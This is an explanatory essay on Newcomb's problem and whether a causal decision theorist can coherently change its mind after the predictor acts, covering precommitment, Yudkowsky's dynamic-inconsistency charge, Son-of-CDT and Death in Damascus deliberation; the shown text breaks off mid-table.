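# Can a causal decision agent change its mind after the predictor has acted? The dispute over the timing of rational choice

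## Newcomb's problem and the two moments at which one can decide

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given one's beliefs and aims. Before you choose, a reliable predictor forecasts whether you will take one box or two, and based on that forecast either puts a large sum in one of the boxes or leaves it empty. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. They also disagree about timing, because someone who deliberates before the forecast seems to have a reason to take one box that someone who deliberates afterwards does not.

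The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". According to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), Nozick noticed that the act with the highest expected utility, as theorists then calculated it, may not be the act to choose. The puzzle reached a wider public through *Scientific American*. In Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick sorted the first 148 letters from readers. Of these, 89 favored taking one box, 37 favored taking both, and 22 proposed to cheat or held that the set-up was impossible. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question in 2020 favored two boxes and 31% favored one. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% favored two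 boxes and 21% favored one, according to a breakdown posted online as *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

### The boxes and the clock

Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. It holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only box B (to "one-box"), and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both (to "two-box"). You know all this, and you care only about the money and value each dollar equally.

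| | Predictor expected one box (B is full) | Predictor expected two boxes (B is empty) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose you learn of the problem at 6AM and can make plans. At 7AM the predictor makes its forecast and fills box B or leaves it empty. At 8AM you choose. Nobody touches the boxes between 7AM and 8AM, and no influence runs backwards in time.

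The predictor foresaw the choice of 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of the people who take both. Schmidtz and Wright repeat a warning from the philosopher Isaac Levi that the share of one-boxers whom the predictor foresaw is not the same as the share of its one-box forecasts that come true. Suppose it expects 10 people in 100 to take one box, and 90% of its forecasts of each kind come true. Then 9 of those 10 people take one box, but so do 9 of the 90 whom it expected to take both. Half of the 18 one-boxers find an empty box, although 90% of the forecasts were right. The usual calculations for Newcomb's problem need the predictor to have foreseen 90% of the one-boxers, which gives a one-boxer a 90% chance of the million.

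### The case for both boxes

One act dominates another when it leads to a better outcome in every possible state of the world. Each column of the table is one such state. If box B is full, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If box B is empty, two-boxing gets you $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. At 8AM you are in one of these columns, though you don't know which, and in either one taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off.

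In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that a friend of yours helped prepare the boxes, knows what is in box B, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. The friend will signal "both" if box B is empty, so that you at least get the thousand, and will also signal "both" if it is full. So you know the advice before you get it, and you can follow it without seeing the signal or even having such a friend.

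Many of the magazine's readers took this argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that this reading was too simple. People who accept the dominance argument expect the predictor to have foreseen their choice and expect to get only $1,000, but they still think taking both boxes is best.

Dominance reasoning is not always reliable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student doesn't study because she reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as given, when studying makes passing more likely. Two-boxers reply that your choice at 8AM is different, because it has no effect on a box that the predictor filled or left empty an hour ago. Some two-boxers, such as Spencer and Wells, don't rely on dominance. Their *Why Take Both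 Boxes?* gives counterexamples to the causal version of the dominance principle and argues for two-boxing from a different principle, which ties rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value. So refuting the dominance argument would not by itself show that one should take one box.

### The case for one box

The rival argument starts from what each choice indicates about box B. Of the people who take one box, 90% find the million there; of the people who take both, only 10% do. Weight each payoff by those chances:

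- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

The predictor could be much less accurate than this. If it is right with probability *q* about either choice, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers whenever *q* × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − *q*) × 1,001,000 + *q* × 1,000, or whenever *q* is above 0.5005. A predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

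One can also redraw the table so that the dominance argument disappears. Schmidtz and Wright set the usual table beside one whose columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken":

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The boxes, the money and the options are the same as before, but now neither row is better in both columns. Whichever row you pick, there is a 90% chance that the first column is the actual one, so one-boxing looks like the obvious choice.

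The two sides disagree about which table to use, but they agree that the states heading the columns must be independent of the acts, since otherwise one repeats the student's mistake. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz traces the whole disagreement to the word "independent". If it means that learning what you do doesn't change the probability of the state, the second table passes, since the predictor has the same 90% chance of being correct either way, and the first table fails. If it means that what you do has no causal influence on the state, the first table passes and the second fails, because when box B is already full, for instance, taking only box B makes the predictor correct and taking both makes it mistaken.

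### Good news and good effects

Each reading of "independent" corresponds to a theory. According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. An evidential agent takes only box B, because learning that it was about to do so would be excellent news about what is in the box. According to causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. A causal agent takes both boxes, because doing so adds $1,000 to its winnings and its choice cannot change what is in box B. Philosophers who defend causal decision theory are called causalists.

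The theories differ over what to use for "the probability of this state if I do that". Evidential theorists use the conditional probability of the state given the act, which is where the 0.9 and 0.1 in the sums above come from. Causalists have several formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one of the earliest to a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of a conditional, such as "if I were to take only box B, the prediction would have been 'one box'". Since an act at 8AM does not affect a prediction made at 7AM, this equals the probability that the prediction was "one box", whichever act I consider.

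Call that probability *p*. It is the probability that box B is full, and the causal sums are:

- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which comes to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 for every value of *p*. At *p* = 0.5 the figures are $501,000 against $500,000.

A causal agent's value for *p* may well depend on what it expects itself to do. If it is sure that it will take both boxes, it should think box B is probably empty and set *p* at 0.1. If it is sure that it will take only one, it should set *p* at 0.9. But the same *p* goes into both lines. An agent sure that it will take both boxes therefore values two-boxing at $101,000, as in the evidential sum, and one-boxing at $100,000. It does not use the evidential sum's $900,000 for one-boxing, because taking one box at 8AM cannot move *p* from 0.1 to 0.9.

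Nozick's example in Gardner's column supports choosing acts for their effects rather than for what they are evidence of. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them carried a dominant gene for a painful disease that kills people in their thirties, and the gene also inclines people toward scholarship. The other didn't carry it. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he picks baseball because choosing the academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" because who his father is was settled decades ago, and playing baseball doesn't make the disease any less likely.

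To a causalist, one-boxing at 8AM is the same error. Nozick, who also thought that dominance applies in Newcomb's problem, was more careful about the inference. Whatever makes the baseball case clear and Newcomb's case hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who relies on the parallel needs to explain why the baseball case is so much clearer. The parallel also requires stipulating that the choice doesn't influence what is in the box. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew this, but would have reason to take only one if they couldn't rule out such an influence.

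### What changes at 7AM

The causal agent's argument for taking both boxes depends on the prediction having already been made, and at 6AM it has not been. Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains before making a forecast. Such a predictor can detect at 7AM a resolution that you formed at 6AM. A firm enough resolution to take one box can therefore help cause that box to be filled, and a causal agent has to count this among the resolution's effects. A resolution formed at 8AM, however firm, comes too late to affect what is in the box.

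Some readers who wrote to *Scientific American* saw this and said they would try to settle on one box if the prediction came after they had started thinking about the problem, but would take both if it came earlier. A few hoped to settle on one box and then change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked in Gardner's column that they "gave the predictor too little credit". Someone who plans at 6AM to resolve on one box and then take both still has that plan at 7AM, and a predictor that foresees the choices of 90% of two-boxers will usually foresee this one.

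A decision algorithm is the procedure by which an agent turns its beliefs and aims into a choice. A traveller who always buys the cheapest ticket and one who always buys the ticket a friend recommends have different algorithms, even on a day when they buy the same ticket. A decision-type is the choice that an agent, given the kind of agent it is, in fact makes in a given problem, treated as a fact about the agent that others can predict. If a regular customer orders coffee after every lunch, the waiter can start the machine before the customer orders. The predictor in Newcomb's problem likewise acts at 7AM on a prediction of your decision-type, which you will not display until 8AM.

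Precommitment is a step taken in advance that makes a later choice certain or nearly certain. For example, at 6AM you might give a lawyer $5,000, which the lawyer will return only if you take just one box. Taking both boxes at 8AM would then gain you $1,000 but lose you $5,000, so even a causal agent takes one. The deposit works by changing the payoffs, and a causal agent would pay well at 6AM for such an arrangement.

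The puzzle begins when there is no deposit. Causalists can grant that preparing for the problem is worthwhile. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their position, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box is itself irrational. A causal agent that did nothing at 6AM therefore reaches 8AM with its payoffs unaltered and the box shut. It wishes it had been a one-boxer an hour earlier, and it may know the familiar complaint that agents like it end up poor. Can it coherently change its mind now and take only box B?

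By the causal agent's own calculation, switching to one box costs it $1,000 and puts no money in the opaque box. But if it is an agent that switches at 8AM, that was probably already true of it at 7AM, and the predictor probably acted on it. This would be reason enough for an evidential agent to take one box, but a causal agent has to ask whether it is a reason at all, or only good news about a box it can no longer affect.

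## The causal agent's answer before the prediction and after it

At 6AM, before the prediction, a causal agent wants to be someone who takes one box, and at 8AM, after it, the agent wants to take both. Critics of causal decision theory think this combination is incoherent whether or not the agent may change its mind. Causalists think it is the right response to two different situations. The amounts the agent would pay at each time show how much its two answers differ.

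### The price of binding and the price of release

The causal agent will take both boxes at 8AM if nothing binds it to do otherwise. It knows this at 6AM, and it knows that the predictor will probably foresee it, so it values its prospects at $101,000. Now suppose someone offers to bind it to one-boxing. Schwarz explains in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that binding turns your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making a decision. The predictor has a 90% chance of foreseeing what the automaton will do, so binding raises the value of the agent's prospects to $900,000. The agent can count the whole increase as an effect of the binding, so it would pay up to $799,000 to be bound. Schwarz, though a two-boxer, calls it uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction.

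At 8AM the bound agent is in front of the boxes. By its usual calculation, taking both is now worth $1,000 more than taking one, so it would pay up to $1,000 to be released from the binding, even if it had paid $700,000 for that binding two hours earlier.

The release has to come as a surprise. If the agent knows at 6AM that a release will be on sale at 8AM for $500, it also knows that it will buy one. The predictor will probably foresee this too, so the binding doesn't help the agent. Its expected payoff falls to $100,500, which is the two-boxer's $101,000 less the $500 price. At 6AM, a bound agent in this position would pay up to $799,500 to have the release office shut, although at 8AM it would want the office open.

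### The charge of inconsistency

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a long paper for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this split as a sign that something is wrong with causal decision theory. His argument comes down to four claims:

1. A problem is time-invariant if an agent who takes a given act at a given time gets the same outcome regardless of when it decided on that act.
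2. Newcomb's problem is time-invariant. The predictor foresees people who make up their minds at 8AM as reliably as it foresees people who resolved at 6AM.
3. A causal agent would settle on one box if it decided at 6AM and on both if it decided at 8AM. It learns nothing new in between, and the two acts lead to results of different value.
4. An agent that decides differently at different times in a time-invariant problem, without having learned anything, is dynamically inconsistent.

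The time-invariance requirement ensures that agents who have a good reason to decide early are not counted as inconsistent. If the predictor foresaw 99% of the one-boxers who decided at 6AM but only 90% of those who decided at 8AM, early one-boxers would average $990,000 and late ones $900,000. It would then be sensible to pay up to $90,000 to decide early. In the standard timeline the predictor is equally accurate with both groups, so agents who pay to decide early receive, on average, the same as agents who make the same choice without preparation, minus the fee.

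Yudkowsky uses the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, as an uncontroversial case of dynamic inconsistency. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yet the second pair of options is the first pair with a 34% chance of getting to play. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch selects either the sure sum or the gamble, and it starts on the sure sum. At noon a die roll has a 66% chance of ending the game. If the game is still on at 12:05, the switch determines what the player plays for. Someone with the Allais preferences will pay a penny before noon to move the switch to the gamble and, if the game continues, another penny to move it back, which leaves the switch where it started and the player two cents poorer.

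Yudkowsky then generalizes from decisions to decision algorithms. An agent is reflectively inconsistent if, by its own present standards, it would rather have a different algorithm. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is in this condition, he argues, because it wishes that its future algorithm would decide differently. He thinks causalists should concede that the causal agent is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem, whatever they think about the charge of dynamic inconsistency. Give the agent the power to rewrite itself at 6AM, and let one option be its present algorithm with the added clause "in Newcomb's problem, take only box B". By causal decision theory's own calculation, adopting the clause brings about a 90% chance of the million. (An agent that prizes its algorithm for itself, apart from any results, might refuse.)

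Reflective inconsistency does not by itself show that an agent is irrational, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A powerful being might fill a box only for people who choose by alphabetical order without considering the consequences. Anyone who cares about consequences would then want to become an alphabetizer, but this is no argument for alphabetizing. Carlsmith (2021) gives causalists a similar reply in *Can you control the past?*, although he rejects their theory. If a superintelligence pays millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio, it may be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief is still false. Causalists can therefore admit that their agent would rewrite itself at 6AM but deny that this counts against its choice at 8AM.

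### Whether any preference has reversed

Causalists reply to the charge of dynamic inconsistency that the agent's preferences have not changed. They differ from those of the player with the switch, who wants the gamble before noon and the sure sum after it. The causal agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing, at both 6AM and 8AM. It buys the binding to influence the predictor, and would have no use for it if the predictor were not going to look.

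Yudkowsky sets out this reply himself and illustrates it with a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first and can cooperate or refuse, and Column can then reciprocate or exploit.

| | Column reciprocates | Column exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row refuses | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Column does better by exploiting, whatever Row has done. Row can see this, so it refuses and each of them gets 2. If Column could commit beforehand not to exploit, and let Row see the commitment, Row would cooperate and Column would get 3. Column should therefore be willing to give up a little, say 0.2, to be able to commit. Its preferences over outcomes stay the same throughout. It wants to affect Row's move, and it can't do that once Row has moved.

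The comparison with the switch also fails when the agent's gains and payments are counted. Suppose a causal agent pays $100,000 for binding at 6AM and $500 for an unforeseen release at 8AM. It does not end up where it started, because the binding very probably led the predictor to put a million dollars in box B. The agent will most likely leave with $1,001,000, less $100,500 in fees.

One can state the difference between the two times exactly with the diagrams that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use to compare decision theories. They represent an agent's decision rule and its act separately. The rule influences the act, and it also influences the prediction, because the predictor works from the rule. The act and the prediction together fix the payoff. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by an intervention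 on the act: set the act by hand, disconnect it from the rule that normally produces it, and see what changes as a result. The prediction does not change, since the act has no influence on it. An intervention on the rule changes the prediction as well. With the figures of the standard timeline:

- Setting the act to "both boxes" is worth $1,000 more than setting it to "one box".
- Setting the rule to "one box" is worth $900,000, and setting it to "both boxes" is worth $101,000.

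The diagram doesn't show times, but they are easy to add. An agent that binds itself at 6AM intervenes on the rule before the predictor has examined it. By 8AM the predictor has finished examining the rule, and the causal agent can only choose the act.

This defense relies on the prediction being made between the two decisions, but in some similar cases it isn't. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, presents one called Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021). Box A is empty, and box B holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box. After you choose, but before you see what is inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75. Betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

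| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A causal agent choosing a whole plan in advance would never include a bet on "right", because each plan with that bet does worse than some plan without it, whichever prediction was made. But when it comes time to bet, the agent is almost certain that the prediction was right, so it bets on "right". Yet the predictor acted before both choices, and nothing relevant happened between the two.

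Schwarz accepts the mismatch between what a causal agent would plan in advance and what it would later do. He calls a plan choosable if the agent could rationally settle on it in advance, sure that it would follow through, and implementable if the agent could rationally take each step when the time came. Dynamic consistency, as he defines it, requires that the choosable plans be the same as the implementable ones. His preferred version of causal decision theory violates this requirement, but he doubts that this is a flaw. He argues that choosing a plan presupposes control over all its steps at once, whereas an agent controls only its current step and should treat its later acts like those of another person. The agent may therefore miss out on a better plan in the same way as two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would have done better by cooperating but neither could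 bring that about alone.

This defense is more general than the claim that no preference has reversed, but it requires a larger concession. A causalist who adopts it has to give up the attractive idea that a rational agent with stable aims can carry out the plan it thinks best.

### The premise in dispute

Yudkowsky does not deny that a decision at 6AM has effects that a decision at 8AM lacks, but he argues that the difference should not count. People who decide at 8AM to take one box find the million as often as people who bound themselves at 6AM. A causalist will say that the early deciders caused the million to be there and the late deciders merely received it. Yudkowsky thinks this distinction describes the quirk that makes the causal agent inconsistent, and that the agent remains inconsistent even with an explanation.

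The two sides agree about how much each person gets and what the agent would pay at each time, but they disagree about the definition of time-invariance. If "it makes no difference when you decide" means that people who decide at different times get the same outcomes, Newcomb's problem is time-invariant and the causal agent is dynamically inconsistent. If it means that the decision has the same causal relations at both times, the problem is not time-invariant and the charge of inconsistency does not apply.

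Yudkowsky's defense of the outcome test starts from an agent at 6AM that is choosing an algorithm and cares only about results. Agents whose algorithm settles on one box at 6AM get the same payoffs as agents whose algorithm settles on one box at 8AM, so the agent has no reason to prefer either algorithm. But suppose an algorithm would choose one box if it decided early and both boxes if it decided late. Whichever act goes with better results, the agent would rather have an algorithm that chooses that act at both times. Judging time-invariance by outcomes therefore links dynamic inconsistency to reflective inconsistency, and Yudkowsky points out that judging it by causal relations instead would break this link.

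The argument shows what a causal agent wants at 6AM, when adopting an algorithm helps to cause the prediction. If the same agent chooses between algorithms at 8AM, with the boxes in front of it, it will find that the one-boxing algorithm costs it $1,000. The outcome test also compares different people, some of whom decided early and some late, and the predictor correctly predicted most people's choices in both groups. The causalist is comparing the options of a single agent whose box B is already full or empty. Yudkowsky still needs a reason why that agent should judge its options by how well other people with the same decision-type have done.

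### Newcomb's Soda

He tries to supply one with a case in which the evidential agent is split. In Nozick's example of the son who chooses baseball, the gene was settled before the son was born, so he could not have made plans beforehand. Newcomb's Soda puts the hidden cause in the near future.

You are about to take part in a trial. Half the subjects, chosen at random, drink a Chocolate Soda, which produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream. The other half drink a Vanilla Soda, which does the same for vanilla. You cannot tell which soda you drank. You then choose either chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

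In front of the ice cream, an evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the soda:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000.
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

Before the trial begins, a binding commitment to either flavor is no evidence about which soda the random procedure will pick:

- Chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000.
- Vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000.

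The evidential agent would pay up to $1,000 before the soda to be bound to vanilla, and after the soda it would pay up to $799,000 to be released and eat chocolate. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent would pay the same two amounts in the opposite order. Here the causal agent's preference doesn't change, because it prefers vanilla by $1,000 both before and after the soda.

The comparison is meant to show that the two theories are in the same position. The evidential agent can argue that eating vanilla is worse news after the soda than before it, so its two decisions were not about quite the same thing. Causalists are unlikely to accept this excuse, since the agent gets the same soda and the same payment whenever it decides. Yudkowsky argues that fairness requires allowing both excuses or neither, so causalists who reject this one cannot excuse their own agent by pointing out that its two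 decisions have different causal relations.

A causalist can reject the parity, because binding yourself to vanilla has no effect on the soda, while binding yourself to one box helps get that box filled. Causal decision theory holds that what an act causes matters and what it is merely evidence for does not, so a causalist who allows one excuse and refuses the other is applying the theory consistently. The argument for parity has more force for someone not yet committed to either side.

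The case also requires that the soda can influence the agent's reasoning. If an agent knows that it will decide by calculation whichever soda it has drunk, the 90% figure does not apply to it. Its chance of having drunk the Chocolate Soda is then 50% whatever it eats, so evidential decision theory recommends vanilla after all. Yudkowsky makes the desire unconscious, and thinks people rationalize so readily that the 90% figure is believable. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can't avoid the correlation by calculating, because the predictor also foresees the choices of agents that calculate.

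Some tests of consistency over time treat the theories differently. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, and argues that standard evidential decision theory violates this principle while standard causal decision theory does not. The proposal has some appeal in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer who looks inside box B will find, whatever is there, that taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more, and could have known this beforehand.

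Yudkowsky put the soda problem and Newcomb's problem to four friends who had not heard of the latter. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and chose vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. Neither theory recommends this second combination, and Yudkowsky admits that four people are too few to establish how common it is. He suggests that people who answer this way may be following a coherent principle of their own, since they choose in the moment what they would have bound themselves beforehand to choose.

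### Gloria and Reena

To show that an agent could follow such a principle, Yudkowsky constructs one named Gloria. He defines her for decision-determined problems, in which the only fact about an agent that affects its results is its decision-type. Chance may also affect the results, as long as the odds are the same for everyone with the same decision-type. Gloria knows how the problem works. She lists the possible decision-types, calculates the expected payoff for an agent of each type, and makes the choice that belongs to the type with the highest.

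In Newcomb's problem her list has two entries, $900,000 for agents who take one box and $101,000 for agents who take both, so she takes one. These happen to be the evidential agent's figures too, but in the soda problem she picks vanilla and the evidential agent does not.

| | Newcomb's problem, before the prediction | Newcomb's problem, after it | Newcomb's Soda, before the soda | Newcomb's Soda, after it |
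| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal agent | One box | Both boxes | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Evidential agent | One box | One box | Vanilla | Chocolate |
| Gloria | One box | One box | Vanilla | Vanilla |

Gloria has no false beliefs about the boxes when she leaves the $1,000 behind. She chooses by checking which decision-type does best, which a short computer program with no views about causation could also do. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent called Randy who watches her and concludes that she must think her choice can cause box B to be filled. Randy assumes that she decides as he does, and he would leave the $1,000 only if he believed this himself.

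Gloria does no better than a causal agent that learns of the problem at 6AM and can bind itself for free. She does better when the causal agent learns of the problem too late or has to pay to bind itself. An agent that has paid $700,000 to be bound takes the same box as Gloria but ends up with $700,000 less. Yudkowsky argues that no other agent can systematically outperform her on decision-determined problems. He does not claim that this makes her more rational than the causal agent, only that causal agents who expect such problems will wish they were like her.

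Reena is a causal agent with the power of resolute choice, meaning she can make a resolution and stick to it. She expects to face problems like Newcomb's but doesn't know which, so she cannot resolve on a particular act. Instead she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in any problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined, that is, whenever her results depend on more than the acts she has already performed. In action-determined problems, she and Gloria already agree. Yudkowsky concludes that with this resolution Reena "transforms herself wholly into Gloria".

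### The successor algorithm

Whether that is true depends on when the predictor gets its information. Suppose Reena can rewrite her algorithm at 6AM, and that the predictor she will meet at 8AM scanned her either at 7AM or at 5AM. The 5AM predictor is good enough to foresee the rewrite and what the rewritten agent will do. She has a choice of two new algorithms:

- The undated algorithm takes one box whenever the predictor is reliable.
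- The dated algorithm takes one box if the predictor scanned her after 6AM, and both boxes if it scanned her earlier.

The two algorithms do the same thing against the 7AM predictor, and each is worth $900,000. Against the 5AM predictor, Reena reasons as a causal agent that the scan is over and nothing she writes at 6AM can change it or what the predictor concluded from it. She therefore calculates that the dated algorithm is worth $1,000 more against this predictor and the same against the other, so she writes that one.

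The 5AM predictor probably foresaw this and left box B empty.

| Time of the scan | Causal agent that never rewrites itself | Reena's dated successor | Gloria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7AM | Both boxes, $101,000 | One box, $900,000 | One box, $900,000 |
| 5AM | Both boxes, $101,000 | Both boxes, $101,000 | One box, $900,000 |

Reena's rewrite can affect what is in the box only if it comes before the scan, even if the money goes in later. If the predictor scans her at 5AM and fills the box or leaves it empty at 7AM without looking at her again, a rewrite at 6AM is too late.

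The dated algorithm is the successor that a causal agent would write for itself if it could. Forum writers call it "Son-of-CDT". Arbital's reference entry *Son of CDT* describes the same division. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, and both boxes if the predictor examined its parent and worked out what the parent would write. Any agents the successor creates keep the original date. If Reena's successor rewrites itself at noon, the result will still one-box against a predictor that scanned it at 10AM. A causal agent that waited until noon for its first rewrite would two-box against such a predictor.

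So a causal agent that can write any algorithm it likes does not become Gloria, because it has no causal reason to extend the resolution to predictors that have already examined it. Yudkowsky's argument works for an agent that expects to be scanned later, and he describes Reena as reasoning from that position when he explains why she changes. His conclusion is too broad if "any problem I ever encounter" includes problems in which the scan came before the resolution. He had been more cautious in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), where he wrote that causal decision theory would modify itself into a "crippled and inelegant" form of his own theory.

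Reena might still end up as Gloria if she had fewer options. Suppose she can only adopt the undated algorithm or stay as she is. Adopting it gains her $799,000 against each predictor that scans her later and, as she sees it, costs her $1,000 against each one that has already scanned her. She should therefore adopt it if she expects more than one later scan for every 799 earlier ones. The 5AM predictor would foresee this and probably fill the box. She would then do better because she couldn't include an exception for earlier scans, even though at 6AM she would have paid up to $1,000 to include one if she expected to face the 5AM predictor.

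Dweomite, a reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay, imagined two convinced causalists who hear of Newcomb's problem and immediately commit to one-boxing in case they ever face it. They extend the commitment to the whole class of such problems and so arrive at a new decision theory without doubting the old one. Another reader, dxu, answered that the two causalists would still take both boxes if the prediction came before their conversation, even if the predictor had foreseen how the conversation would end. dxu concluded that "there's no real way for a CDT agent to fix itself". A third reader, Vladimir Nesov, compared the causal agent to one that steadily stops caring about whatever it can no longer influence. Such an agent can rewrite itself to prevent further losses, but this does not make it care again about what it has already stopped caring about.

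The same reasoning applies to an agent that first hears of the problem at 8AM, an hour after the scan, and wants to rewrite its algorithm immediately. The best algorithm it can write, judged by its own causal reasoning, takes one box against any predictor that scans it from 8AM on but takes both boxes in the current problem.

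## When a causal agent does change its mind after the prediction

"Changing one's mind" can mean three things. An agent that is still deliberating may revise its leaning toward an act it has not yet chosen. An agent that has made a plan may drop it when the time comes to carry it out. An agent may also replace the decision algorithm that produces its leanings and plans. Under causal decision theory, an agent may revise its leaning at 8AM, and sometimes must, because it should use all its evidence, and its leaning is evidence about what the predictor did at 7AM.

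### How a leaning becomes evidence

Your confidence that box B is full should be 90% when you are sure of one-boxing and 10% when you are sure of two-boxing, so it should lie somewhere in between while you are undecided. Let *y* be the probability you currently give to taking one box. The probability that box B is full is then 0.9*y* + 0.1(1 − *y*), or 0.1 + 0.8*y*. At *y* = 0.5 this is 50%. If you notice yourself leaning towards one box and *y* reaches 0.75, it rises to 70%. It rises because you have learned something about yourself that the predictor probably learned an hour earlier, even though the contents of the box have not changed.

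Whether this should affect your choice depends on the problem. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) gives the standard example in which it should, adapted from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, and tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

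Now suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book based on predictions made weeks earlier. Death will wait in the city the book names, and the man will die if and only if he is there tomorrow. The predictions have the usual 90% reliability. Let *x* be the probability the man gives to going to Aleppo rather than Damascus. The chance that Death waits in Aleppo is then 0.1 + 0.8*x*, by the same calculation as before.

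| Probability he gives to going to Aleppo | Chance that Death waits in Aleppo | Chance of surviving in Aleppo | Chance of surviving in Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

A causal agent should prefer Aleppo while he expects to stay in Damascus. But as he becomes more inclined to go to Aleppo, he should increasingly expect Death to be there, and once *x* is above 0.5 he should prefer Damascus. The two cities look equally good only at *x* = 0.5. An evidential agent is indifferent from the start, because he has a 10% chance of surviving given either choice.

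In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) applies Brian Skyrms's theory of such deliberation, called deliberation dynamics, to the man's problem. At each moment the man compares the two acts using his current beliefs. He then becomes more confident that he will do whichever act looks better, updates his beliefs about the book, and compares the acts again. Skyrms says that a rule for revising these probabilities "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act exactly when the act looks better than the outcome the agent currently expects.

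Whether the man's deliberation settles depends on how strongly he reacts. Suppose he starts at *x* = 0.9, where his chance of survival is 0.64 higher in Damascus, and always shifts *x* by a quarter of the difference between the two survival chances. He moves to 0.74, then to about 0.64 and 0.59, and gradually approaches 0.5. If he instead shifts *x* by one and a quarter times the difference, he jumps to 0.1 and then alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Armendt notes that deliberation in continuous time avoids such swings, and that deliberation in separate steps also settles if the reactions weaken over time.

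The resting point need not be at 50%. Suppose survival is worth 100 units to the man and the camel for the journey costs him 8. Going to Aleppo is then worth 82 − 80*x* and staying is worth 10 + 80*x*. These are equal at *x* = 0.45, where each act is worth 46. At that point he thinks he is somewhat more likely to stay than to go, but he has no reason to prefer staying.

### The same deliberation in front of the boxes

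In Newcomb's problem, the agent's leaning changes the probability that box B is full, just as the man's leaning changes the probability that Death is in Aleppo. But in Newcomb's problem the change doesn't affect which act is better.

| Probability the agent gives to one-boxing | Probability that box B is full | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | $820,000 | $821,000 |
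| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
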